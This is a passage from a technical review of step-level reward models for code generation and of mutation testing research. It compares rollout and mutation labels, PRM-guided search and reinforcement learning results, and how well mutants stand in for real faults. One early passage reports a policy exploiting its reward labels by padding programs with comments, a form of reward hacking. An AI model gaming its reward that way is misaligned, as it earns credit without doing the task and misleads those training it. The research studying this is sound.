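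Dai and colleagues trained on about 30,000 problems with tests, from a private collection. They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning with tests as the only reward for code, and sampled programs from four stages of that run so that the PRM would see the kinds of code it would later have to score. Besides rewarding each line, the PRM then served as the starting point for the value function, the part of the training procedure that estimates how well a partial program will turn out. Table entries are pass@1 in per cent, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of 612 more recent programming problems:

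| Policy | Benchmark | Tests only | Tests and PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MBPP | 62.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LiveCodeBench | 27.5 | 30.1 |
| Doubao-Lite | HumanEval | 65.1 | 70.9 |
| Doubao-Lite | MBPP | 61.9 | 63.8 |
| Doubao-Lite | LiveCodeBench | 28.2 | 29.8 |

The PRM did better in all six comparisons, though in the first by less than one problem. The benefit came from programs longer than 100 tokens. On shorter ones, the PRM made no difference or slightly hurt results.

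The policy also learned to exploit the labels. A comment never makes a recoverable prefix unrecoverable, so comments after such a prefix earned +1, and they are easier to write than code. Dai and colleagues responded by labelling comments 0 and dividing each line's reward by the number of lines in the program.

### How often do twenty completions miss?

If each completion succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $K$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.1$ and $K = 20$ this is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so about 12% of such prefixes get a false negative label. The rate depends heavily on how hard the problem is for the model:

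| Chance that one completion passes | Chance that all 20 fail |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 82% |

Binary search makes matters worse because one false rejection can mislabel many lines. In a 16-line program whose only fatal line is the last, the search should accept the cuts at lines 8, 12, 14 and 15 and then reject line 16. If $p$ is 0.1 at each of these four cuts, the chance of accepting them all is $0.878^4 \approx 0.60$. In the other 40% of cases, the search places the error too early. If it wrongly rejects the first cut, lines 8 to 15 all wrongly get negative labels.

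In an example from Dai and colleagues, the task was to find the shortest lowercase string that doesn't occur inside any of a list of forbidden passwords. The search accepted a helper function but rejected the header of the next function, `def generate_strong_password():`, because no completion that started from it passed. A header with no body is hardly a mistake, and the trained PRM, which had not seen this program, gave it a score of +0.87. The PRM's scores turned negative only two lines later, at a condition that is part of the faulty algorithm. Training on many noisy labels had apparently averaged out some of the noise.

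Labelling lines by searching for a recoverable prefix doesn't always work, as an experiment with different selections of the data suggests. With a PRM trained on all the labelled programs, Doubao-Lite reached a pass@1 of 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, lower than the 28.2% it reached without any PRM. The best result, 29.8%, came from keeping only programs that failed but had at least one accepted prefix. This selection leaves out the programs for which the search never found a recoverable prefix. In those programs, every line is labelled −1, including harmless ones that only read the input.

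Dai and colleagues instead propose that a PRM mostly memorizes the answer when all programs for a problem pass or all fail. Neither explanation fits every result. Removing the problems on which every program was hopeless gave 27.8%, but also removing those on which every program passed brought the figure back to 26.9%. These comparisons are weak evidence, because one point is only about six problems.

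Rollouts can produce false positives too. A completion may work around a bad line, or it may contain a bug that the tests miss. More completions and stronger models reduce false negatives but make workarounds more likely, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily give better labels.

### Correcting noisy rollouts

Other systems measure much the same thing. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) labels code steps by whether any of several completions passes all the tests. Zhang and colleagues use the share of completions that pass, which keeps more information than a yes or no. With 20 completions and a true success rate of 0.1, the standard error of that share is still about 0.07. *R-PRM* (2025), which covers mathematics, describes rollout estimates as expensive and inevitably biased and noisy.

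In Zhang and colleagues' system, the bias also arises because three different models wrote the programs, but only one, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, wrote the completions. The score of a prefix from OpenAI's o4-mini therefore depends on how well Qwen can continue it.

Their correction method starts from the observation that tests give a much more reliable verdict on finished programs than rollouts do on unfinished ones. Each prefix $j$ has a rollout score $\hat r_j$ and an adjustable correction $\theta_j$, and the sum is kept between 0 and 1. Training alternates between two updates:

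$$\hat\phi(\theta) = \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_\phi(\text{prefixes}),\; \hat r + \theta\big), \qquad \min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\hat\phi(\theta)}(\text{finished programs}),\; y\big).$$

First, the PRM $f_\phi$ takes one training step of size $\eta$ towards the corrected prefix scores. The method then adjusts the corrections in the direction that would have made the updated PRM better at predicting the test results $y$ of finished programs. This gradually changes any prefix score that makes the PRM's predictions worse.

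There is little evidence that these corrections help. On 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, with the PRM choosing among eight programs from o4-mini, the full system solved 80.9% and the version without corrections solved 80.2%, a difference of one problem. The full system also beat an existing PRM, Skywork-PRM, with four other code models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the corrections, but the two PRMs also differ in their training data and their definition of a step. The method doesn't test whether a corrected score is true. It favours scores that help predict final results, which a PRM could use without locating the error correctly.

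### Cost, noise and whose errors

| | Mutation labels | Rollout labels |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed | one edit and one run of the tests per changed step | up to 100 completions and test runs for a 16-line program |
| Main cause of false negatives | the original suffix doesn't fit a usable line | the model fails to complete a recoverable prefix |
| Main causes of false positives | the tests miss the bug | the tests miss the bug, or the completion works around it |
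| Effect of changing the model | none, once the edit exists | the labels can change |
| Whose errors get labels | injected ones | the policy's own |

Binary search takes more compute than mutation, but the gap is smaller than it first looks because one search labels the entire program. A hundred completions for 16 lines is about six per line, and the search stops sampling at a cut as soon as one completion passes. Still, each completion is a substantial piece of a program, while a teacher model writes only a line or a block to make a mutation, and an operator rule needs no language model. Dai and colleagues list the compute required as a limitation.

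Rollout errors are partly random, so more samples or more training data can reduce them, except on problems the model almost never solves. Errors from a fixed suffix are systematic, so more data reinforces them. For example, if the teacher keeps renaming variables and the old suffix keeps crashing as a result, those examples are all mislabeled in the same way.

The strongest argument for rollouts is that they label errors in the policy's own code, which are the errors the PRM will encounter. It's hard to tell from the published results whether this justifies the compute rollouts require. Ye and colleagues write that they couldn't compare the methods directly because Dai and colleagues used a closed model. Dai and colleagues also report results for the public Qwen2.5-7B, but their training problems are private, so a direct comparison still isn't possible.

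### Labels from static analysis and stack traces

Some step labels need neither a replacement line nor a new completion. Besides comparing vulnerable and repaired code, *SecCodePRM* uses expert annotations and static analysers, which look for dangerous patterns without running the code. These labels can cover flaws that ordinary tests would never trigger. But static analysers do poorly on unfinished programs, so the labels have to come from complete code even though the PRM will score partial code. The method also gives a negative label to any function that calls the vulnerable one, so a negative label doesn't necessarily mark where the flaw arose.

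In *BOOSTAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assign credit to the edited lines of a patch, a set of changes meant to fix a bug. If the patched program fails, they read the stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when it failed. Edited lines on that call path count as harmful, and unrelated ones stay neutral. When the trace isn't clear enough, they fall back on cruder rules.

Unlike most work on code PRMs, this study compared its labels with human judgment. Human reviewers agreed with 82% of the labels taken directly from traces and 64% of those from the cruder rules. Adding the line-level model to reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python bugs, from 38.3% to 40.7%.

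A stack trace shows where a program failed, which may be far from the cause. If `count = 0` replaces `n = 0` in the counting function, the program crashes at line 4, and the trace points there. If `n = 1` replaces `n = 0`, the function returns normally and the failure occurs later, in the test that checks the result, so the trace contains no line of the function.

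## Do reward models trained on mutated code improve code generation?

Reward models trained on mutated code seem to improve code generation a little. Two research groups have trained code PRMs on mutation labels and measured the effect on pass rates. Most of the gains are a few points or less, on code models first released in 2023, and some amount to a handful more problems solved. The best result comes from an experiment that used the labels without a PRM.

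### Searching line by line

Ma and colleagues trained their PRM by fine-tuning Meta's Code Llama 7B (2023) on mutation labels from MBPP. They then used it to guide the Python versions of Code Llama 7B and 13B on HumanEval, whose problems were not used to make the labels.

Their search builds a tree of partial programs in which each node adds one line. One limit, $B$, caps how many next lines the model may propose at any node, and another, $T$, caps the total number of rounds. Each round works as follows:

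1. If the current node has fewer than $B$ children, the model proposes another next line, and the PRM scores it 1, 0 or −1. If the score is 1, the search moves to that line at once, without checking whether a better one exists.
2. If the node already has $B$ children, the search moves to a neutral child if there is one.
3. If there is no neutral child either, the search goes back to the parent node.

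The search stops when a proposed line ends the program. If $T$ rounds pass first, the model finishes the program from the current node without further scoring.

In the function that counts the numbers up to `k`, if the model proposes `if x < k: n += 1` and the PRM scores it −1, the model gets another try and may write `<=`. Backtracking is for errors that the PRM missed. If the search has accepted `for x in xs[1:]:`, which skips the first number, the usual loop bodies all lead to a wrong program. The PRM would have to score $B$ of them negative before the search went back to the loop header.

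The training data don't prepare the PRM for this, because every training prefix is reference code. It may well score `if x <= k: n += 1` as positive after the bad header, since that line is positive after the right one. The published pseudocode also returns a program as soon as its last line arrives, before checking that line's score, so it accepts a wrong final `return`.

The results on HumanEval, as pass@1, were:

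| Model | Sampling without a PRM | Search with the PRM | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama Python 7B | 36.6% | 41.5% | 38.4% |
| Code Llama Python 13B | 41.5% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

The search scored 4.9 points higher than ordinary sampling with the smaller model and 3.0 points higher with the larger one. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these gains amount to about 8 and 5 problems. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests that each was measured by testing one program per problem. If so, the larger 13B model's gain could easily be luck. Even if the search solved five new problems and lost none, five changes would all go in the same direction 1 time in 16 when neither method is better.

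Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token, is a stronger baseline and needs no PRM. Ma and colleagues took its scores from the Code Llama paper. Compared with greedy decoding, the gains shrink to 3.1 and 1.2 points, or about five and two problems. The search also uses more computation than either baseline, because the model may write several versions of a line. Ma and colleagues don't compare it with another method that uses the same amount of computation, such as writing several programs and letting an ORM choose one, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from step scores.

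They suggest that a PRM helps less when the policy is much more capable than the PRM, which would fit the smaller gain for the 13B model. The low sampling temperature of 0.2 may also help explain the modest gains. At that setting, a model's proposals for a line are often nearly identical, so the model may generate the same line again after it is rejected.

### Filtering finished programs

A second experiment by Ma and colleagues avoids some of these complications. They had StarCoder, an open code model from 2023, write 100 programs for each HumanEval problem. Discarding every program in which the PRM marked any line negative raised the share of correct programs from 30.13% to 36.66%. None of these programs had been mutated, so the PRM's scores carry some information about the correctness of ordinary model-written code.

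How much information follows from Bayes' rule, which relates the odds that a program is correct before and after the filter:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{kept})} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

Filtering raised the odds that a program was correct from 0.43 to 0.58, so a correct program was about 1.3 times as likely to survive the filter as a wrong one. The same calculation for Ma and colleagues' mathematics PRM, which was trained on human labels, gives a ratio of about 3.8 on MATH. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the models that wrote the solutions differ. But it fits poorly with their explanation that their search gained more in code than in mathematics because the code PRM was better at recognizing negative steps. The code PRM was better on its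 evaluation data, but it separated right from wrong less well on the StarCoder programs it had to filter.

Even the ratio of 1.3 may overstate how well the PRM filters programs, because the accuracy figures pool the programs for all problems. Suppose 50 of 100 programs pass on one problem and 10 of 100 pass on another, which gives 30% overall. If a filter discards half of the second problem's programs at random and keeps everything else, we'd expect 55 of the remaining 150 to pass, or 36.7%. This is almost exactly the measured gain, even though the filter can't tell a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem. A PRM could behave a bit like this because harder problems need longer programs, which have more lines that it might mark negative. Best-of-N needs a PRM that can rank programs for the same problem, and the pooled figures don't show whether this one can.

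### Rewarding each line during training

In the preprint version of PRLCoder, Ye and colleagues used the PRM to train a policy model, CodeT5+, a 2023 model with 770 million parameters, which is small even for that year. They fine-tuned it on the 374 MBPP problems that also supplied the step labels, ran reinforcement learning on 400 others, and tested it on 100 more, with 200 programs per problem.

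They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. As the policy writes a program, a separate value model predicts how much reward is still to come. If the reward turns out higher than predicted after a token, that token has a positive advantage $A_t$ and training makes it more likely. A negative advantage makes it less likely. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the program. PPO maximizes the average of

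$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where the clip function limits $\rho_t$ to a small range around 1. The policy then gains nothing by changing a token's probability a lot in a single update, which keeps training stable.

The reward here is the PRM's score at the end of each line, minus a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy. It doesn't include test results. Dai and colleagues add PRM scores to a reward from tests, so the test results can counteract their PRM's errors. Ye and colleagues' policy learns only what the PRM rewards, so their experiment is a harder test of the labels.

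They compared PRLCoder with several ways of training the same policy. One used an ORM trained on the mutation data, and another used an ORM trained on the teacher model's rankings of whole programs. PPOCoder, an earlier system that Ye and colleagues reran for the preprint, takes its reward from the results of compiling and testing. Finally, they used the PRM for rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on selected samples of its own output and needs no reinforcement learning. The results on the extended version of MBPP, in per cent, were:

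| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 18.0 | 41.6 | 60.3 |
| ORM, mutation data | 20.1 | 39.7 | 57.9 |
| ORM, teacher's rankings | 18.2 | 41.9 | 62.0 |
| PPOCoder | 18.5 | 42.4 | 61.9 |
| PRM, rejection sampling | 18.3 | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| PRM, PPO | 18.7 | 43.0 | 63.8 |

The main evidence for PRLCoder is its pass@80, the chance that at least one of 80 generated programs is correct, which rose from 60.3% to 63.8%. This gain is useful if something can pick out the correct program afterwards. For someone who wants one working program, the relevant measure is pass@1, which the PRM raised by 0.7 points and the ORM trained on the same kind of data raised by 2.1.

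Ye and colleagues suspect that the mutation data contained so many wrong programs that the ORM leaned towards judging code as wrong and penalized some correct programs. That might explain the lower pass@80 but not the higher pass@1. A simpler possibility is that the ORM made the policy's programs less varied. A policy that repeats its most reliable approach will do better on the first try and gain less from the next 79. The pattern didn't hold on HumanEval, where the same ORM raised pass@100 from 38.0% to 40.1% and the PRM raised it to 41.8%. The PRM also beat the ORM on HumanEval pass@1, by 13.6% to 13.2%, a difference of less than one problem.

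The preprint stresses the gains on complex tasks, measuring complexity by the length of the reference solution. In the longest group, pass@80 rose from 50.0% to 59.6%. But the overall averages fit the group results only if this group has about 16 of the 100 test problems, so the gain is about one and a half problems. Dai and colleagues also found that their PRM helped mainly with longer programs, which makes the pattern more believable than these 16 problems alone would.

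Ye and colleagues also list three general-purpose language models with 8 to 137 billion parameters, the largest of which has a pass@80 of 61.4%. They copied these figures from the 2021 paper that introduced MBPP, which was published before they added their own tests. Before any reinforcement learning, CodeT5+ was already within about a point of the largest model, so we can learn little about the PRM from this comparison.

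### How many good lines does the reward model reject?

Ye and colleagues report that the preprint's PRM classified 76% of held-out steps correctly, with 84% accuracy on positive steps and 65% on negative ones. Labeling every step positive would have given 56% accuracy. The held-out steps were made with the same mutation recipe as the training steps, so these figures measure how well the PRM recognizes mutated lines in reference solutions. Reinforcement learning depends on the PRM's accuracy on programs CodeT5+ writes, which these figures don't measure. If steps from the same problem appeared in both the training and held-out sets, even the figures for mutated code are too high.

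An accuracy of 84% per line sounds decent, but programs have many lines. If errors are independent, the chance that the PRM flags at least one line of a correct program with $n$ lines is $1 - 0.84^n$:

| Lines in a correct program | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 97% |

A ten-line program with one wrong line gets at least one flag about 93% of the time. A filter like Ma and colleagues' would then keep 17% of the correct ten-line programs and 7% of the faulty ones. It would raise accuracy but discard most of the correct code. In practice, errors aren't independent, because a PRM that flags one line of an unusual program will probably flag others. False alarms would therefore affect fewer programs, mostly those that look least like MBPP's reference solutions.

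PPO tolerates scoring errors better than a filter does because it adds up line scores instead of rejecting a program for one bad line. Random errors partly cancel over thousands of programs, but consistent errors don't, and the policy can learn to exploit them, as Dai and colleagues' policy did by adding comments. Ye and colleagues' formula doesn't divide the reward by the number of lines, so extra harmless lines with positive scores still increase the total. In the later version, they instead told the policy not to write comments, to keep them from interfering with process supervision.

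### The labels without a reward model

The EMNLP version is a much larger test. Ye and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and trained a PRM based on the smaller language model MiniCPM-2B, using line-level labels from APPS+. They set aside about a quarter of APPS+ for testing, roughly 1,850 problems, so one percentage point is about 18 problems.

Besides PPO with this PRM, they tried DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected steps. DPO doesn't use a reward model, which could score the policy's own programs incorrectly, and the policy doesn't write any programs during training.

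The baselines include a "basic" ORM, which they trained on mutated and refactored whole solutions, and three earlier systems that learn from test results. PPOCoder is one. RLTF also uses the error messages and their locations. StepCoder adds a method for long programs and takes account of which parts of the code actually ran. Pass@1 in per cent was:

| Training | APPS+ | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
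|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| Fine-tuning on APPS+ | 30.0 | 71.9 | 60.3 | 17.8 |
| Basic ORM | 30.8 | 76.3 | 64.0 | 19.6 |
| PPOCoder (copied figures) | 32.1 | 76.8 | 63.8 | – |
| RLTF | 32.4 | 77.9 | 64.5 | 21.4 |
| StepCoder (copied figures) | 36.1 | 78.7 | 67.0 | – |
| PPO with PRM, lines | 35.2 | 77.8 | 67.6 | 22.6 |
| DPO, lines | 36.7 | – | – | – |
| DPO, blocks | 38.8 | 79.5 | 69.4 | 24.2 |

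The comparison most favourable to the PRM is with the basic ORM. Both models learned from mutations of the same APPS+ solutions, and the PRM led by 4.4 points on APPS+, or about 80 problems. This lead is the best evidence so far that labelling individual steps of mutated code adds something beyond labelling whole mutants. It reverses the preprint's pass@1 result, where the ORM trained on mutation data scored higher. Ye and colleagues say that this kind of data makes a poor ORM because it is skewed towards wrong answers, so the basic ORM is a weak baseline.

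PPO with the PRM scored 35.2% on APPS+, slightly below the 36.1% for StepCoder, the strongest system trained on test results. Ye and colleagues copied the StepCoder and PPOCoder results from other work because those systems' reinforcement learning code wasn't public. They chose test problems at random by the same procedure, but may not have drawn the same problems. A difference of less than a point between separate samples of this size could easily be due to chance. On MBPP, the PRM beat StepCoder by 0.6 points, or three of 500 problems.

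DPO by block scored highest on every benchmark, including 38.8% on APPS+. It led StepCoder by 2.7 points overall and by 3.2 on competition problems, where it solved 11.8%. DPO uses the labelled pairs directly, so this result supports the mutation data rather than the PRM.

It also doesn't show what in the data helped. Imitating reference solutions isn't enough, since fine-tuning on them gave only 30.0%. But the preferred steps also include refactorings by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, so the policy may have learned from that model's coding style as well as from the contrast with the bugs. There is also no DPO run on pairs of whole programs, though the data for the basic ORM could have supplied them. The advantage over the ORM could therefore come from DPO itself instead of from labels on individual steps.

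### Why did lines do worse than blocks?

Ye and colleagues blame the weak PPO result on the line-level data or on the PRM, which reached only about 75% accuracy in training. They cite two drawbacks of single lines, unimportant content and long prefixes. These could well have hurt the PRM, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DPO by line doesn't use a PRM and still scored 2.1 points below DPO by block.

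Replacing PPO and the PRM with DPO, using the same line-level labels, added 1.5 points. Switching from lines to blocks then added another 2.1, so the size of the step mattered at least as much as the training method. One likely reason is that line labels are less often correct, because a rewritten line is more likely than a rewritten block to clash with the original suffix. Blocks also give the policy a longer passage to learn from in each pair.

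Ye and colleagues never ran PPO with a PRM trained on blocks. They conclude that process supervision reaches its full potential only when blocks and DPO are combined, but PPO with a block-level PRM might have recovered much of the difference. They also say that process supervision makes training faster and steadier, citing curves of falling training loss. The methods minimize different losses on different data, so a smoother curve for one doesn't mean its policy writes better programs.

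### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether mutation labels are better or worse than rollout labels, the main alternative. A controlled comparison would use the same training problems, policy and base model for the PRM, and change only the source of the labels. It would also have to equalize either the number of labels or the computing spent on them, because mutation labels take much less computing to produce. If rollout labels gave better results with equal numbers of labels but worse results with equal computing, mutation would still be the better choice for most users.

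No study published up to early October 2026 appears to have tested this. The gains reported for the two methods can't substitute for such a test because they are measured against different baselines. Ye and colleagues report a 3.6-point gain on MBPP for a policy trained using PPO with a PRM, compared with one that had no reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues report a 3.0-point gain on MBPP for Qwen2.5-7B from adding a PRM to reinforcement learning that already used tests.

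The closest experiment from 2026 compares label sources but doesn't use mutations. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with labels on individual functions, either from running the code or from a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, that read each function and its tests. The language model recognized most failing functions but also wrongly reported faults in many correct ones. On LiveCodeBench, the policy scored 12.7% with labels from execution and 11.2% with labels from the language model, while on MBPP the two were nearly equal. Wrongly labeling good steps as negative therefore seems to do some harm, and a fixed suffix produces this kind of error in mutation data. However, the effect was small and didn't appear on every benchmark.

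Code may not need step labels at all. *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024) compared PRMs that score lines of reasoning with rewards from running finished programs, and found the execution rewards more effective. It trained one PRM on 13,644 labels from GPT-4o and another on 836 steps that three of its authors had checked by hand, with only moderate agreement. These labels apply to reasoning in words, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a PRM trained on mutated code. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-eight experiment with o4-mini, an ORM reached 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, only two problems behind the 80.9% of their rollout-trained PRM. The model solved 77.1% with a single attempt, so the ORM achieved most of the PRM's improvement without step scores.

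The mutation studies also used weak policies compared with that experiment. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved about a fifth of an earlier, larger set of LiveCodeBench problems. Nobody has reported whether a PRM trained on mutation labels helps a model as strong as o4-mini, whose remaining mistakes are unlikely to come from something as simple as a swapped operator.

Trying this approach would require training a new PRM. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) needed step scores to guide a different kind of code generator. It surveyed the open code reward models in September 2026 and found only two that score steps. Neither had all three of public weights, a stated license and a demonstration on completing functions, so the researchers used a mathematics PRM on Python instead.

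## How well do mutants stand in for real faults in software testing?

Mutants are decent substitutes for real faults when grading a test suite, because tests that kill many mutants also tend to catch real bugs. But a typical mutant looks little like a real bug in code. Researchers have studied both points for decades, using bugs that people wrote. For mutation labels, resemblance to real bugs in code matters more, since a PRM reads programs without running them.

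### Two assumptions from 1978

Mutation testing goes back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), in which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward made two assumptions about bugs. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that programmers "create programs that are close to being correct", so most bugs are small departures from a correct program. According to the coupling effect, a set of tests that catches every simple error is "so sensitive that it also implicitly distinguishes more complex errors". In *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021), Stein, Herbold and colleagues point out that the 1978 paper did not prove that programmers are competent in this sense.

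The hypothesis concerns the text of programs, while the coupling effect concerns which tests fail. To make coupling precise, let $K(f)$ be the set of tests that fail on a program with fault $f$. A mutant $m$ is coupled to the fault if

$$K(m) \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad K(m) \subseteq K(f),$$

meaning that at least one test kills the mutant and every test that kills it also exposes the fault. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) uses essentially this definition.

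The definition doesn't mention code at all. Suppose that a programmer solves the earlier problem, counting the numbers in a list that are at most `k`, by sorting the list:

```python
from bisect import bisect_left

def count_at_most(xs, k):
    return bisect_left(sorted(xs), k)
```

`bisect_left` returns the position where `k` would go in the sorted list, before any numbers equal to it. The function therefore counts only the numbers below `k`, and the programmer should have used `bisect_right`. This fault gives the same results as the mutant `if x < k: n += 1`, so the two are perfectly coupled and exactly the same tests catch both, although they share almost no code. A tester can use the mutant in place of the fault, but a PRM that has learned to reject `x < k` inside a loop may still accept `bisect_left`.

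### Do tests that kill mutants also catch real faults?

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults in Space, a 5,905-line program from the European Space Agency. Engineers had found and corrected 38 faults in it during testing and use. The researchers made mutants by replacing constants and operators, negating conditions and deleting statements, and ran every tenth one. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests from a pool of 13,585. The median suite detected 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults.

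They repeated the experiment on seven small programs in which experienced engineers had planted realistic faults by hand. The test suites caught a larger share of the mutants than of the planted faults, by an average of 22 percentage points. This is partly because the engineers had discarded any fault that 350 or more tests detected. Still, the result suggests that bugs designed to be realistic can be less typical of real bugs than those made by a simple rule, at least in how hard they are to detect.

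Andrews and colleagues say their result supports the "competent programmer assumption", which they describe as the idea that tests which kill mutants will detect programmers' faults. This idea is actually the coupling effect. Their experiment doesn't compare the text of mutants and faults, so it provides no evidence about whether programmers' mistakes resemble mutations.

Matching averages are fairly weak evidence even of coupling, because they don't show that the suites that killed more mutants also caught more faults. In 2011, Namin and Kakarla studied the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutants killed and faults caught. Much of the early evidence also comes from this one program. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) lists ten earlier studies of mutants and real faults, four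 of which use the same 38 faults.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) worked on a much larger scale in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, 321,000 lines in total, for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. Of 1,179 candidates, they kept the 357 that they could compile, reproduce and separate from unrelated edits. These faults became the core of Defects4J, a collection that many later studies use. The researchers also made about 230,000 mutants of the corrected code, using operators much like those applied to Space.

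Their main experiment follows what developers do after they discover a bug. It starts with a test suite that missed the fault and adds one test that exposes it. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, the improved suite should also kill more mutants. The outcome depended heavily on statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests run:

| Coverage after adding the test | Pairs of suites | Pairs where the new suite killed more mutants |
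|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 258 | 153 (59%) |
| Higher | 222 | 209 (94%) |
| All pairs | 480 | 362 (75%) |

A test that reaches new code will probably kill some mutants there, whether or not they are closely related to the fault. Such tests killed 28 additional mutants on average, compared with 2 for tests that reached nothing new. The 59% is therefore the fairer figure. If we count faults instead of pairs, 73% were coupled to at least one mutant, but this figure doesn't control for coverage.

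In a second experiment, Just and colleagues used 35,141 test suites that three automatic tools had written. For 194 faults, some suites caught the fault and others missed it. The researchers compared the mutation scores of these two kinds of suite, counting only mutants in code that both ran. The suites that caught the fault had significantly higher scores for 182 of the 194 faults. The chance that a suite that caught the fault outscored one that missed it averaged between 66% and 81%, depending on the program. A 50% chance would mean no relation. Mutation score also predicted fault detection better than coverage did.

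*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) studies everyday development, using a system that shows programmers only one mutant per line because running them all would take too much computation. It reports that such mutants are coupled to past high-priority bugs, and that developers come to write stronger tests when they see mutants or expect to. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) reports that later work on an enlarged version of Defects4J also found high coupling rates.

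### Why does the size of the test suite matter?

Papadakis and colleagues object that Just and colleagues didn't control for the number of tests. A larger suite has more chances to kill mutants and to catch faults, so both would rise with suite size even if mutants had nothing to do with real faults.

To check this, they used 231 of the Java faults and 70 faults from four C programs, although a summary in the paper gives the total as 420. They combined the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew thousands of random suites for each fault. Mutation score and fault detection were moderately to strongly correlated when they ignored suite size, but the correlation was weak or negligible among suites of equal size.

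But the same study found that the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. To see how both results can hold, suppose that a program has 500 mutants and only one test in the pool catches a certain fault. That test also kills two mutants that no other test kills, so adding it to a suite raises the score by 0.4 percentage points. Suppose that 20% of the random suites contain this test, and that the scores of equal-sized suites have a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between the score and catching the fault is then

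$$r = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma} = \frac{0.4\times\sqrt{0.2\times 0.8}}{3} \approx 0.05,$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in the score, $p$ is the share of suites with the test, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The correlation is close to zero even though both mutants are perfectly coupled to the fault, because the other 498 mutants account for nearly all the variation in scores. Yet a suite that kills all 500 mutants must contain the crucial test and will always catch the fault.

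This is probably close to what happened. Papadakis and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults and that the rest added noise to the scores.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) defend the earlier result in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Four of the eight authors also worked on the study by Just and colleagues. Chen and colleagues argue that suite size doesn't distort the comparison and that holding it fixed is unrealistic, so researchers shouldn't do it. In practice, larger suites tend to have higher mutation scores, and earlier work found that small suites with high scores and large suites with low scores were unattainable. When Chen and colleagues built suites by adding tests until the mutation score stopped rising, the suites caught more faults than those built the same way for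 coverage, but were also substantially larger.

This dispute matters when choosing a limited number of tests. It matters less for step labels, because MBPP has only three tests per problem, and adding tests that kill more mutants should catch more wrong programs whether the improvement comes from targeting mutants or from having more tests. The coupling research therefore supports one use of mutants in building a PRM, which is to check the tests before using them to label steps. Ye and colleagues asked their teacher model for tests with full path coverage, and could also have asked for tests that kill the surviving mutants.

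### Which real faults were coupled to no mutant?

For 95 of their 357 faults, Just and colleagues found that the test exposing the fault killed no additional mutants. They inspected these faults by hand and judged that better mutation operators could handle 32 of them. The other 63 were:

| Type of fault | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong or needlessly complicated algorithm | 37 |
| Extra code that the developer had to delete | 7 |
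| Call to a wrong but related method in the same program | 5 |
| Error that depends on where the code is used | 4 |
| Numerical error, such as overflow | 4 |
| Misuse of a library's rules | 3 |
| Wrong constant that only a specific replacement would reveal | 3 |

Wrong algorithms are by far the largest group and the hardest to express as a mutation label. If a programmer sorts a list by the wrong key and builds the next thirty lines on that order, replacing a single step in a correct program will not reproduce the result.

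But many of the uncoupled faults are tiny. In one, the developer searched for the first dot in a name with `indexOf` instead of the last dot with `lastIndexOf`. This looks like a mutation, but the usual operators don't swap one library method for another. In another, the program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by testing `u * v == 0`. This fails for very small nonzero numbers, because their product can round to zero. The fix changes only that condition, to `(u == 0) || (v == 0)`.

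A real fault can therefore be small enough to look like a mutant without being coupled to one, while the `bisect_left` fault is coupled to a mutant it doesn't resemble. Whether a fault counts as coupled also depends on the existing tests. In one case, the fault was a missing check for an empty value, which another method performed correctly. Other tests had already killed every mutant of that method, so the test that exposed the fault killed no additional mutants.

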